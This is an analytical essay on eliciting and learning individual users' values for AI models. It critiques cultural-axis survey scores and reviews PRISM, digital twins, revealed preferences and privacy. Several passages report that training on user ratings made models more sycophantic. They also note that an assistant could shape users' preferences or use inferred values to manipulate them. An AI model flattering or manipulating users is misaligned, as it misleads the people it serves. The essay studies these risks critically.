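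Random choices would also put many people in the quadrants. Someone with two scored choices on the traditional axis and three on the survival axis who chose at random would have a 6/9 chance of an off-centre score on the first axis and a 20/27 chance on the second. The chance of both is 49 percent, so about half of such people would land in a quadrant, with about an eighth of the whole group in each. The scores would cluster around "balanced", as the real ones did.

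Participants weren't choosing at random, because they strongly preferred the default. But they could have had identical tastes and still got different scores, because they saw different prompts and the four answers often differ in usefulness as well as in values. When the prompt is about changing a flat tyre, the survival answer gives step-by-step instructions, while the self-expression answer suggests that changing a tyre can be meditative. When it is about how early to get up before work, the survival answer adds up the minutes, while the self-expression answer asks what would nourish the user's body, mind and spirit. On other prompts, such as the one about public speaking, the self-expression answer also has useful advice. If everyone preferred the most useful answer, a person who saw the tyre and alarm clock prompts would appear to favour survival, and someone who saw other prompts would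 appear to favour self-expression.

We would need to know whether a person who picks the self-expression answer on one prompt is more likely than others to pick it on the next. The paper reports no such estimate of reliability and no comparison with random choices, though the data would allow both. A researcher could subtract each prompt's average score to remove the effect of shared tastes, then correlate the same person's choices on different prompts. If that correlation were 0.1, the earlier formula for Cronbach's alpha, with 2.7 choices in place of five questions, would give a reliability of about 0.23, so more than three quarters of the variation between people would be noise. A reliability of 0.7 would require 21 scored choices per person on each axis. If Americans kept choosing the default as often, each would have to judge about 54 prompts per axis to make that many scored choices.

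People may well differ in the way Zhang and colleagues describe, and it would be surprising if nobody consistently preferred answers that mention duty or faith. But we can't tell from the scores how many people do, and a developer shouldn't treat one person's score from a handful of choices as a measure of anything lasting.

### What does the 41 percent mean?

Zhang and colleagues found that the English answers of 21 language models align with only 41 percent of human preferences. To get this figure, they gave the models the same prompts and let them answer freely, 20 times each. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the balanced one that participants had seen and judged which was more secular-rational, or more in line with self-expression. The researchers scored these judgments as 1, 0.5 or 0 and averaged them as they had for people. Nearly all the models' scores were in the secular-rational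 and self-expression quadrant. In Hindi, some models moved towards the other poles.

The researchers next took the models' lowest score on each axis and found that 41 percent of people scored at least that high on both. This doesn't mean that people would like a model's answer 41 percent of the time. An American who chose Llama's default on most prompts could still be among the other 59 percent because of two or three choices on the rest.

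With so few choices per person, the figure is also very sensitive to where the lowest model falls. If the cut-off were exactly 0.5 on both axes, 42 percent of people choosing at random would reach it, again assuming two scored choices on one axis and three on the other. If the cut-offs were just above 0.5, only 12 percent would. A result of 41 percent is therefore compatible with people having no consistent preferences along the axes.

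The judge's errors add more uncertainty. On the English answers written for the study, it agreed with the researchers' labels 80 percent of the time for the traditional axis and 89 percent for the survival axis. If its errors go equally in both directions, they pull the models' scores towards the middle, which makes the cut-off too low and the 41 percent too high. If it tends to mislabel long, well-organised answers as secular-rational, the cut-off is too high and the 41 percent too low. The accuracy test can't rule this out, because it used answers of two or three sentences, while the models could write at length.

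Zhang and colleagues use the two Inglehart-Welzel (IW) axes as a test case because if the usual ways of collecting preferences miss even such broad differences, they will probably miss finer ones. They don't endorse describing all human preferences by these axes. They also "do not advocate for deploying models optimized solely for any particular IW values", including the traditional and survival-minded values that the result might suggest favoring.

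### Do people's survey answers predict their ratings?

The study tells us which answers people chose but not where they stand on the cultural map, because participants didn't answer the WVS questions. Adding the ten map questions would have made a direct test possible. Suppose people's true positions correlate at 0.3 with their true preferences over responses. If the survey score has a reliability of 0.56, as estimated earlier, and the response score has one of 0.23, the correlation in the data would be

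0.3 × √(0.56 × 0.23) ≈ 0.11

That looks tiny, but with 3,000 people per country the standard error is about 0.02, so the researchers would have noticed it.

Dang and colleagues' small Vietnamese study comes closest to testing whether the survey axes predict which AI responses people prefer, but its participants decided what someone should do in a dilemma, not which chatbot answer they liked. All the other available evidence is indirect.

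*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) linked survey profiles to ratings of real conversations. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, described their values, wrote instructions for an ideal AI model and rated how important it was that a model be factual, creative, in line with their values and so on. Each participant then held about six conversations on topics of their choice. In each conversation, they rated up to four models' responses to their opening message on a scale from 1 to 100, with the numbers hidden. They continued with the model they liked best, then said how much each quality had mattered in their choice.

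The importance people gave a quality such as creativity in the survey correlated only weakly with the importance they gave it after a conversation. WVS questions, such as those about petitions, are much less related to choosing between chatbot responses, so the answers are unlikely to better explain why someone picked a particular response.

The scales may partly explain the weak correlation. Nearly everyone rated factuality, fluency and helpfulness as very important, with averages of 86 to 89 out of 100, and ratings that hardly vary can't predict much. But this explanation doesn't apply to whether a model should reflect the user's values, where people disagreed widely, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the particular conversations, models or task design could also have weakened the link.

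Values may affect what people ask about more than which answer they prefer. Kirk and colleagues grouped the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion predicted which topics people raised. Some did, but people of many backgrounds raised every topic. Zhang and colleagues would have missed any such effect, because they gave all participants the same pool of prompts. They acknowledge that people might judge answers to their own questions differently. Caterina's attachment to her parents might show mainly in her mentioning them, in which case the assistant can respond to what she wrote.

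People's backgrounds are also only modestly related to the values they say they want in an AI system. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that gender, education and cultural region were the most consistent predictors. People with a graduate or professional degree were more likely to ask for truthfulness (a coefficient of 0.107) and prudence (0.119), and less likely to ask for politeness (−0.112). If, for example, 41 percent of people with these degrees and 30 percent of others asked for truthfulness, and each group made up half of all users, education would account for only about 1 percent of the variation in who asks for it. The study suggests that German scepticism about machines may explain some requests for prudence, but offers no firm explanation for the other variations.

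General value questionnaires did little better in *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), which asked people whether particular uses of AI were acceptable. Of the questionnaire measures, only loyalty had a significant effect on both whether people thought an application should exist and whether they would use it, with a coefficient of 0.20 for each. Oddly, participants seldom mentioned loyalty when they explained their judgements in their own words, and talked more about care and fairness. With several measures tested, one significant result could be partly luck, though this is unlikely for the effect on whether an application should exist (p < 0.001). The study is also about whether AI should do something at all, rather than how an assistant should word its advice.

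Value questionnaires may still describe people well. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants compared two charts of their values, one based on their answers to Schwartz's questionnaire and one that a language model inferred from their casual chats. Without knowing which was which, three quarters thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better. The model was at a disadvantage on values that never came up in conversation. So a survey can capture values that a person's chats don't reveal, but if those values rarely come up, they may have little to do with which responses the person likes.

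In May 2026, the lead researcher on PRISM published a follow-up that tested whether a profile helps a model please its owner. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 of the original participants back after two years. Each of them talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- an off-the-shelf Llama model
- a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt
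- a Llama model trained on the ratings of all PRISM participants together
- a Llama model trained on the same ratings, but with a component that learned each participant's own preferences

For some people, the description in the prompt contained only demographic facts such as age, gender and employment. For others, it also included a profile that GPT-4o had written from their stated preferences, past conversations and ratings. Adding the profile made a minimal difference. People preferred both of the trained models to the one prompted with a description, and the model trained on their own preferences was only marginally better than the one trained on everybody's.

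Most people seem to like many of the same things in a response. Some of these things aren't good for them, since training on the ratings made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more eager to form a relationship with the user. The overlap in preferences suggests that a short description of Caterina, whether from a survey or a form, wouldn't greatly improve the answers she gets. But the result depends on what the models can do with a description. A small Llama model may not be able to use "devout, close to her parents" to give better career advice, even if a thoughtful friend could. Participants' preferences may also have changed, since two years had passed.

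Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using their PRISM profile, and judge the four models in their place. The simulated participants got the overall ranking of the models roughly right, but did much worse on individual judgements. The real participants were consistent enough that far better predictions were possible, but GPT-4o didn't achieve this even with a fairly rich profile that included people's own account of their values. A newer model might get more out of the same profile.

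## Can asking individuals or watching their choices do better?

A developer who wants to know what kind of advice Caterina would like about Rotterdam can ask her, which gives elicited preferences, or watch which answers she picks, which gives revealed preferences. Unlike a survey average, both are about Caterina herself, but either can be wrong about her.

### Turning a person's answers into a target

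An assistant can use Caterina's earlier answers by keeping them in its prompt. She could also write a short statement of what she cares about, such as that she wants to stay close to her parents but hates being told what to do. Or she could give a reason whenever she prefers one response to another. According to Zhang and colleagues, annotators gave reasons for 44 percent of the choices in the Community Alignment dataset. One annotator liked a response for its measured advice and for recognising that children develop at their own pace. Unlike the choice alone, a reason like this helps the developer guess what the annotator would like in answer to a different question.

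A developer can turn any of this into a target by training a model to predict the person's ratings, then favouring responses with a high predicted rating. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested how well a short written profile of a person's values predicts their ratings in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. One language model, the encoder, reads some of a person's ratings and writes a profile of the values that might explain them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. Another, the decoder, reads only the profile and predicts the person's other ratings. The researchers trained the decoder on half of the people and tested it on the rest.

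They measured how much each kind of information about a person improves the predictions:

information = average of −log P(answer), knowing nothing about the person − average of −log P(answer), knowing something

Suppose the decoder gives Caterina's actual answer a probability of 0.40 with no information about her, 0.50 with her past ratings, and 0.47 with only her profile. The useful information is then ln(0.50/0.40), or 0.22, for the ratings and ln(0.47/0.40), or 0.16, for the profile. The profile therefore preserves about 72 percent of the useful information in the ratings.

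In the four larger datasets, the profiles kept over 70 percent. They also held more information than background facts such as age and gender in every dataset that recorded such facts, except a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation is a strong clue. One of the four larger datasets is weaker evidence about people because its "raters" are abstract values and duties.

In another of the datasets, 160 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Sorting them into two groups by value profile predicted their judgements better than sorting them by country. The two value groups differed mainly in how sensitive people were to offensive language, which no question on the cultural map covers.

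Sorensen and colleagues also tried the method on the PRISM ratings of chatbot responses, but with about 8,000 ratings the results were too noisy for firm conclusions. The groups they found there differed in whether people preferred simple answers or nuanced, comprehensive ones. This fits the earlier evidence that most users care more about a response's style than its stance on traditional values.

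### Can a model predict one person's answers?

The WVS itself provides a good test, because each respondent answered hundreds of questions. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) turned 253 of the questions into statements such as "I feel very secure these days". They showed a model up to 200 statements that a respondent had agreed with and had it predict which statements that person would agree with on 39 other questions. They did this for 800 people, using three different sets of 39 questions. In the coarse version, the model only had to pick the right side, such as secure or insecure, while in the detailed version it had to pick the exact answer.

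| Method | Correct, coarse | Correct, detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, knowing nothing about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, with background facts | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, with 200 answers | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Small Llama model trained on WVS answers, with 200 answers | 74.7% | 60.6% |

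Given 200 of a person's answers, GPT-4o predicted their other answers less accurately than a rule that always guesses the world's most common answer. The 200 answers were still informative, because copying the majority view of the respondents who shared the most answers with the person got almost three quarters of the coarse answers right, without any language model. GPT-4o did worse because it didn't capture how answers go together in real populations.

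The trained models also allow a fairer comparison between background facts and answers. A model trained and tested on background facts got 67.4 percent right, and one trained and tested on people's answers got 73.5 percent. If 65 percent is the score for knowing nothing about a person, the facts add about 2.5 points and the answers about 8.5. Jiang and colleagues didn't report how well a country's most common answer would do, which is the comparison we most want to see. On a question such as the importance of God, it should do considerably better than the world's most common answer.

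The gains depended heavily on the subject. With 200 answers, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 37 to 73 percent on religion and from 54 to 72 percent on trust. It didn't improve on economic values, and it fell from 35 to 30 percent on the national goals that help define the survival axis. So knowing a lot about Caterina's other opinions may not help much in predicting what she would give up for a secure job.

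Newer models have not solved the problem. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a Dutch panel that interviews the same people repeatedly. The researchers gave models information from before 2023 about 500 people and had the models predict each person's answers to the panel's regular questions in 2023. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 percent of answers exactly with no information about the person and 50.7 percent with 34 background facts. A summary of past answers raised this to 52.1 percent, and adding the most relevant past answers in full raised it to 53.1 percent. The models did best where most people agree and worst for people with unusual views, who have the most to gain from a personalized assistant.

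A model can score high on accuracy yet predict little of how individuals differ. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, built "digital twins" by giving GPT-4.1 a person's answers to about 500 questions. They compared each twin with its human counterpart in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They defined accuracy as 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the range of the scale. The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 0.817 for people who answered the same questions twice in an earlier study. But models given only 14 demographic facts did about as well as the twins. The correlation between twins and people was about 0.2 on average, so the twins accounted for roughly 4 percent of the variance between people on a typical outcome.

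Accuracy can be high while correlation is low, because guessing the average is often nearly right. If half of the people answer 4 and half answer 6 on a scale with a range of 10 points, a model that always guesses 5 has an accuracy of 0.9 but can't distinguish one person from another. On one outcome, a feeling of lacking control, the 500 answers raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 0.89 to 0.91. Correlation is the more useful measure for an assistant, which has to identify how Caterina differs from other people, and personal answers improve it. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports the same problem in personality tests, where models with a low average error often just stay close to what is typical of the population.

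Models can predict people's answers better when given richer material about them. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview over 1,000 Americans for two hours each, and gave a model the transcripts. The participants answered the test questions twice, two weeks apart, to measure how consistent their own answers were. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the model given only the interviews predicted answers to a general social survey 83 percent as accurately as participants reproduced their own, compared with 74 percent for a model given demographics. Peng and colleagues point out that such well-known surveys may have been part of the model's training data. Their own studies were mostly new, which may partly explain why their twins scored worse.

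It may also matter which of a person's answers a model sees. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) describes the evidence on summaries as mixed, because summarizing interviews reduced accuracy only slightly, while summaries of survey answers did worse than the full record in an earlier test. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), exact accuracy was 62.3 percent with a summary of the answers relevant to each new question, compared with 57.3 percent with the full record. For Caterina's question about Rotterdam, a few answers about her parents and her job may be more useful than 500 about other topics.

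### What goes wrong when people answer questions?

All these methods take the person's answers as correct, but an answer depends partly on how the question is asked, as the Canadian experiment on national goals showed. Similarly, Caterina might agree both that an assistant should respect her independence and that it should warn her about risks, so a developer who asked about only one would get a misleading picture.

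People also give answers that make them look good. Caterina may say she wants blunt criticism because that sounds mature, then dislike it when she gets it. She may also never have thought about whether an assistant should bring up her duties to her family. If a form asks her to rate this from 1 to 10, she will probably give a number, but she may be making up her mind as she reads the question. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) draw on psychological research to argue that people generally construct preferences from their reasons and values as needed, instead of consulting a ranking they already have.

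People's survey answers are partly stable over time. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) uses data from people who answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. The variation in how people departed from each question's average answer was 61 percent stable and 39 percent noise, so a person's earlier answer should correlate at about 0.61 with the later one. A model with a full record of the person's other answers recovered only 9 percent of the stable part. If a developer needs to know something about Caterina, asking her directly is much better than inferring it from her other answers.

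The 61 percent is an upper limit on how much of the variation reflects what people really think. If Caterina exaggerates her love of criticism both times, or a badly worded question misleads her both times, the error counts as stable. Repeating a question detects random error but not this kind of bias. Changing the wording the second time, or comparing her answers with her choices, would detect some of it.

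In PRISM, people's survey answers were only weakly related to what they said had mattered in their choices, which isn't encouraging for abstract questions. Showing Caterina two drafts and asking which she prefers and why is probably better than asking how much she values creativity. She could also correct what the assistant has inferred about her. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit their value profiles, since several values could explain the same ratings and the encoder may pick the wrong one.

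### How do researchers get from a choice to a preference?

Economists developed revealed preference theory to avoid relying on what people say. According to the theory, choosing one of two available things shows that a person prefers it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain how AI researchers adopted this idea. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots on human judgements, people compare responses, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the ones they choose. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

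People don't always choose the same thing, so the usual model lets them make mistakes. The probability of choosing response A over response B is

P(A) = exp(βU_A) / (exp(βU_A) + exp(βU_B))

Here U is how much the person values each response, and β is how reliably they pick the better one. If β is 0 they choose at random, and if it is very large they always pick the one they value more. Taking logarithms gives

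β(U_A − U_B) = ln(P(A) / P(B))

If Caterina chooses cautious advice over ambitious advice in 73 out of 100 similar cases, the right-hand side is ln(73/27), or about 1. She might have a difference in value of 1 and a reliability of 1, or a difference of 2 and a reliability of 0.5. We can't tell from her choices alone whether she has a strong preference and reads carelessly or has a weaker one and reads carefully. Her choices would also fit a difference of −1 and a reliability of −1, meaning she values ambitious advice more but tends to pick the option she values less. We rule this out by assuming that people roughly try to get what they want, which the data don't prove.

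The formula also assumes that adding an option doesn't change how the others compare. Suppose Caterina likes a cautious and an ambitious answer equally and chooses each half of the time. If the developer adds a second cautious answer that differs only in wording, the formula predicts that she will choose each of the three a third of the time. But she would probably still choose the ambitious one about half of the time. A reward model trained on these choices could then score ambitious advice higher than before, just because a near-duplicate was added.

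A further assumption is that people can always compare their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom. Someone might have no preference between the two without being indifferent. If Caterina were exactly indifferent between the jobs in Bari and Rotterdam, an extra 20 euros a month from one of them should make her prefer it. If it doesn't, the jobs may be good in ways that she can't measure on one scale. An interface that makes her pick a response will record a preference even if she doesn't have one.

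*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) objects that a system learning only from observed preferences will copy people's oversights instead of serving their interests. Caterina might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because she noticed different things in each pair. No utility function U can reproduce all three choices, and an assistant that imitated them could keep switching her from one option to another. The article proposes that developers rule out such cycles from the start, because almost everyone would agree they are mistakes. Ruling out cycles doesn't help when someone is consistently wrong about what is good for them.

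### Learning from advertisements

If choices reveal preferences, developers could use records of what people do online instead of surveys and paid annotators. Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHA*, tried this with 1.47 million advertisements from the public ad library of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The library shows what share of an ad's views came from each US state and from each combination of age group and gender. Because large states get more views of everything, the researchers divided each state's share of views by its share of the population. A state with 1 percent of the population and 2 percent of the views gets a ratio of 2, while a state with 12 percent of the population and 16 percent of the views gets 1.33. The researchers interpret the higher ratio as a sign that the first state is more interested in the ad.

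They turned the ads into 50 million training examples. In some, a model had to predict which group an ad appealed to most. In others, it had to write an ad for a given group or rewrite one to suit a different group. They then tested the trained Llama models on survey questions. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means the model's answers were closer to the human answers.

| Test | Llama 2 13B chat | After training on ads | Llama 2 70B chat | After training on ads |
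|---|---|---|---|---|
| US opinion polls (OpinionQA) | 84.3 | 89.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| Opinions across countries (GlobalOpinionQA) | 84.0 | 87.3 | 83.6 | 86.3 |
| US General Social Survey | 83.5 | 85.6 | 89.9 | 93.9 |

Surprisingly, training on American ads helped models with survey questions from other countries. But the study provides no evidence about individuals, because the researchers never saw what any one person did. Before training, they checked that groups with similar ad patterns also have similar opinions. The correlation was 0.87 for pairs of regions and 0.65 for pairs of groups defined by age and gender. Like Robinson's figures for the American states, these correlations between groups may not hold for individuals. The researchers also tested the models against the answers of whole populations. Training on ads is therefore an alternative to survey averages, with the same limits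 for an individual like Caterina.

The data also probably don't record choices. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe them as engagement, but the library's figures show who saw an ad. They acknowledge that who sees an ad depends on the advertiser's targeting as well as on people's interests, and adjusting for population doesn't remove the effect of targeting. If a company advertises its boots mainly to men in Texas, the figures reflect the company's guess about those men. Advertisers have good reason to guess correctly, which may be why the training works, but in that case the model is learning from advertisers' knowledge of groups.

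### People can only choose from what they are shown

A choice between chatbot responses is better evidence, because a particular person read the options and picked one. But it can only reveal preferences about ways the options differ. If all four responses to Caterina's question assume she should put her career first, her choice can't show that she would have liked one that starts with her parents.

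This happens often. Zhang and colleagues had models write four responses to everyday prompts in the usual way, with each response generated independently. On average, only 15 percent of these sets contained a response expressing traditional values, and 30 percent contained one expressing survival values. If every prompt were alike, 15 percent would mean that a single response has a 4 percent chance of being traditional, because

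1 − (1 − 0.04)⁴ ≈ 0.15

At that rate, a person would have to read about 23 independent responses to have a 60 percent chance of seeing a traditional one, and few people would read that many.

The model rarely writes traditional or survival responses by default. Zhang and colleagues instead told it to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional response to 60 percent and the share with a survival response to 53 percent, although the instruction named neither.

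They then tested what a model can learn from each kind of set. They made three versions of the PRISM dataset, pairing its opening messages with different responses: independent ones from a single Llama model, the original ones from 21 different models, and Llama responses written together so that they would differ. GPT-4o played the user and always picked the response closest to a given value, such as traditional values. They trained two Llama models on these choices, using several methods, and had GPT-4o judge how often the trained model's answers expressed the value more strongly than the original model's.

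With independent responses, the fine-tuned models won little more than half of the comparisons, about what chance would give. Using 21 models instead of one didn't solve the problem. When the responses were written to differ, the fine-tuned models won about 70 to 90 percent. The improvement also held for secular-rational and self-expression values, which models usually express, because a model can't learn to prefer even those answers without seeing alternatives.

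GPT-4o made all the choices here, and it applied one value far more consistently than a person would. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of options can hide a preference, but not how many people have such preferences. GPT-4o also both picked the training responses and judged the results, although it agreed with human labels only 86 percent of the time on the traditional axis and 78 percent on the survival axis. Zhang and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for comparing the datasets, since the same model judged all of them. That seems right, but the trained models may have learned GPT-4o's idea of survival values, which could differ from what Caterina would recognise as caution.

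Responses written to differ in values can also differ in usefulness, as the ones about the flat tyre did. The Community Alignment dataset partly addresses this by letting annotators choose a default response, not written to represent a particular value, in the first set of each conversation. Annotators' stated reasons could also help distinguish those who rejected a response for its values from those who found it unhelpful.

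### Habit, engagement and flattery

Even with good options, people choose for reasons that have little to do with what they want from an assistant. They may pick the first response, or the kind they picked last time, because comparing four texts takes effort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard such habits as a sensible way to save time, and suggest giving more weight to decisions made after longer thought. For example, a developer could give Caterina's choice more weight if she read both drafts to the end.

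Engagement is poor evidence of what people value on reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many recommender systems show people what they are most likely to engage with, on the assumption that this is what they find most rewarding. If Caterina asks about Rotterdam every night for a month, the number of messages doesn't show whether the assistant is helping her think or keeping her worried.

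Flattery is harder to deal with, because people may choose it even when they are paying attention. *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns that users might prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to real understanding. Models trained on PRISM participants' ratings have already become more sycophantic. Caterina may pick a draft that calls her brave over one that points out she hasn't checked the rent, and regret it after she has moved.

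An assistant can also change what people prefer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI, so a system that satisfies those preferences may have respected them or may have shaped them. Suppose an assistant always gives Caterina short, confident advice, and after six months she prefers it. Her choices now match the assistant's behaviour, but we can't tell from her choices whether the assistant adapted to her or she adapted to it.

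### Are preferences the same as values?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a deeper objection to using either elicited or revealed preferences. A preference ranks options but leaves out the reasons. Caterina and Giulia might both prefer the draft that advises staying in Bari, Caterina because her parents are getting old and Giulia because she dislikes change. If the hospital in Rotterdam then offered a flat with room for two parents, Caterina might want to hear more, but Giulia would not. A model that had learned only their shared preference would treat them the same way.

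They propose that people judge options by several distinct values, weigh those values against each other where they can, and then decide. An assistant should try to learn both the values and how someone weighs them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes a similar criticism of preferences but doubts that written value statements are enough either, because free text has no agreed structure for what a value is. For example, "I care about my family" could mean living nearby or earning enough to support them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* adds that standard training treats all feedback the same way, whether it comes from a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

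Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people often don't need to reflect on their values for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where they can usually weigh cost against quality without much trouble. Many requests to chatbots are like this, and learning preferences from choices may work well enough for them. Caterina's decision is different because it affects most of her life and the values at stake are hard to compare.

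Another reply is to use the preferences people would have if they knew more. Caterina might change her mind if she understood Dutch taxes, and an assistant could reasonably aim at her better-informed view. But if she moved, she might also come to value independence much more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that no amount of information can settle which of her preferences should then count.

They propose aligning a general assistant with a shared ideal of what a good assistant does, rather than directly with each user's preferences. A good assistant would admit that it is unsure what Caterina wants, help her see the options clearly, and not pretend to know which is better when she can't compare them. It would also respect other people's interests. They argue that much current training works this way in practice, because developers ask annotators to judge how helpful or truthful a response is,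 rather than what they would want for themselves. *Position* (2026) similarly recommends that developers aim for what people, on reflection, hope for from AI, such as accuracy over flattery.

This would solve part of the problem, since an assistant that lays out the options for Caterina doesn't need a precise estimate of her values. But somebody has to decide what a good assistant does, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think everyone affected should have a say. That means asking people again, with all the faults of stated answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences in order to help. The assistant can then treat those preferences as evidence about what would help the user and weigh them against other evidence, such as the reasons the user gives.

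Preference data may be too poor to show what individuals value. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), many training datasets contain largely nonsensical conversations in which people pick the less absurd of two unrealistic responses. A better theory of values won't help a developer who has only such data.

### Privacy and cost

Individual data take a lot of time and money to collect. Park and colleagues needed two hours of conversation per person, and the participants in Peng and colleagues' study had spent about 145 minutes on the original questions. Zhang and colleagues paid their annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. A user won't spend two hours on a form before asking about a job, so an assistant has to learn mostly from a few questions and from what comes up in conversation. In the meantime, it can use partial pooling to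 combine its first guess with the user's answers.

The data are also sensitive. Jiang and colleagues warn that a system could use someone's values to manipulate their political views or behaviour, and that people may reveal more to an assistant that seems to share their outlook. An inferred profile may contain things the person never chose to disclose. For example, an assistant might work out from Caterina's questions about shifts and Sunday mornings that she has stopped going to Mass, and she may not want that recorded.

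Some of this risk is avoidable. Sorensen and colleagues found that on two of the four larger datasets, assigning each person to one of eight common profiles predicted their ratings about as well as giving each person their own profile. On the other two, the common profiles lost much of the information. Where the common profiles work well, an assistant could store only which one fits the user best and delete the rest. Users could also write their own profiles and decide what to leave out, though this would lose some accuracy.

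The table compares the sources of information for an assistant that serves one user.

| | Survey averages | Survey axes | Elicited preferences | Revealed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they use | Answers from other people in the user's country | The user's own answers to the ten map questions | The user's answers, statements or reasons | The user's choices or behaviour |
| Whom they describe | The average resident | The user, on dimensions that separate countries well | The user | The user, unless the data are grouped, as with the ads |
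| How well they predict the user's views | Fairly well on religion, poorly on trust | Roughly, since nearly half of the variation in a score may be noise | Well for the question asked, less well for others | Past ratings help to predict similar ratings |
| How well they predict which responses the user likes | Five countries chose similar mixtures of values | No direct test | A written profile added little in PRISM-X | Training on a person's own ratings did only marginally better than training on everyone's |
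| Need for the questions to work alike across countries | Yes | Yes, if one rule applies to all users | No, if the answers serve only that user | No, if the choices serve only that user |
| Main sources of error | Differences between compatriots | Adding up answers that barely go together, and reading too much into the labels | Wording, wanting to look good, making up an answer on the spot | The options on offer, habit, flattery |
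| Cost to the user | None | A few minutes | From one question to a two-hour interview | Little effort, but continual observation |
| Privacy | Only the country | Includes views on God, abortion and homosexuality | The user can decide what to say | The system may infer things the user never disclosed |
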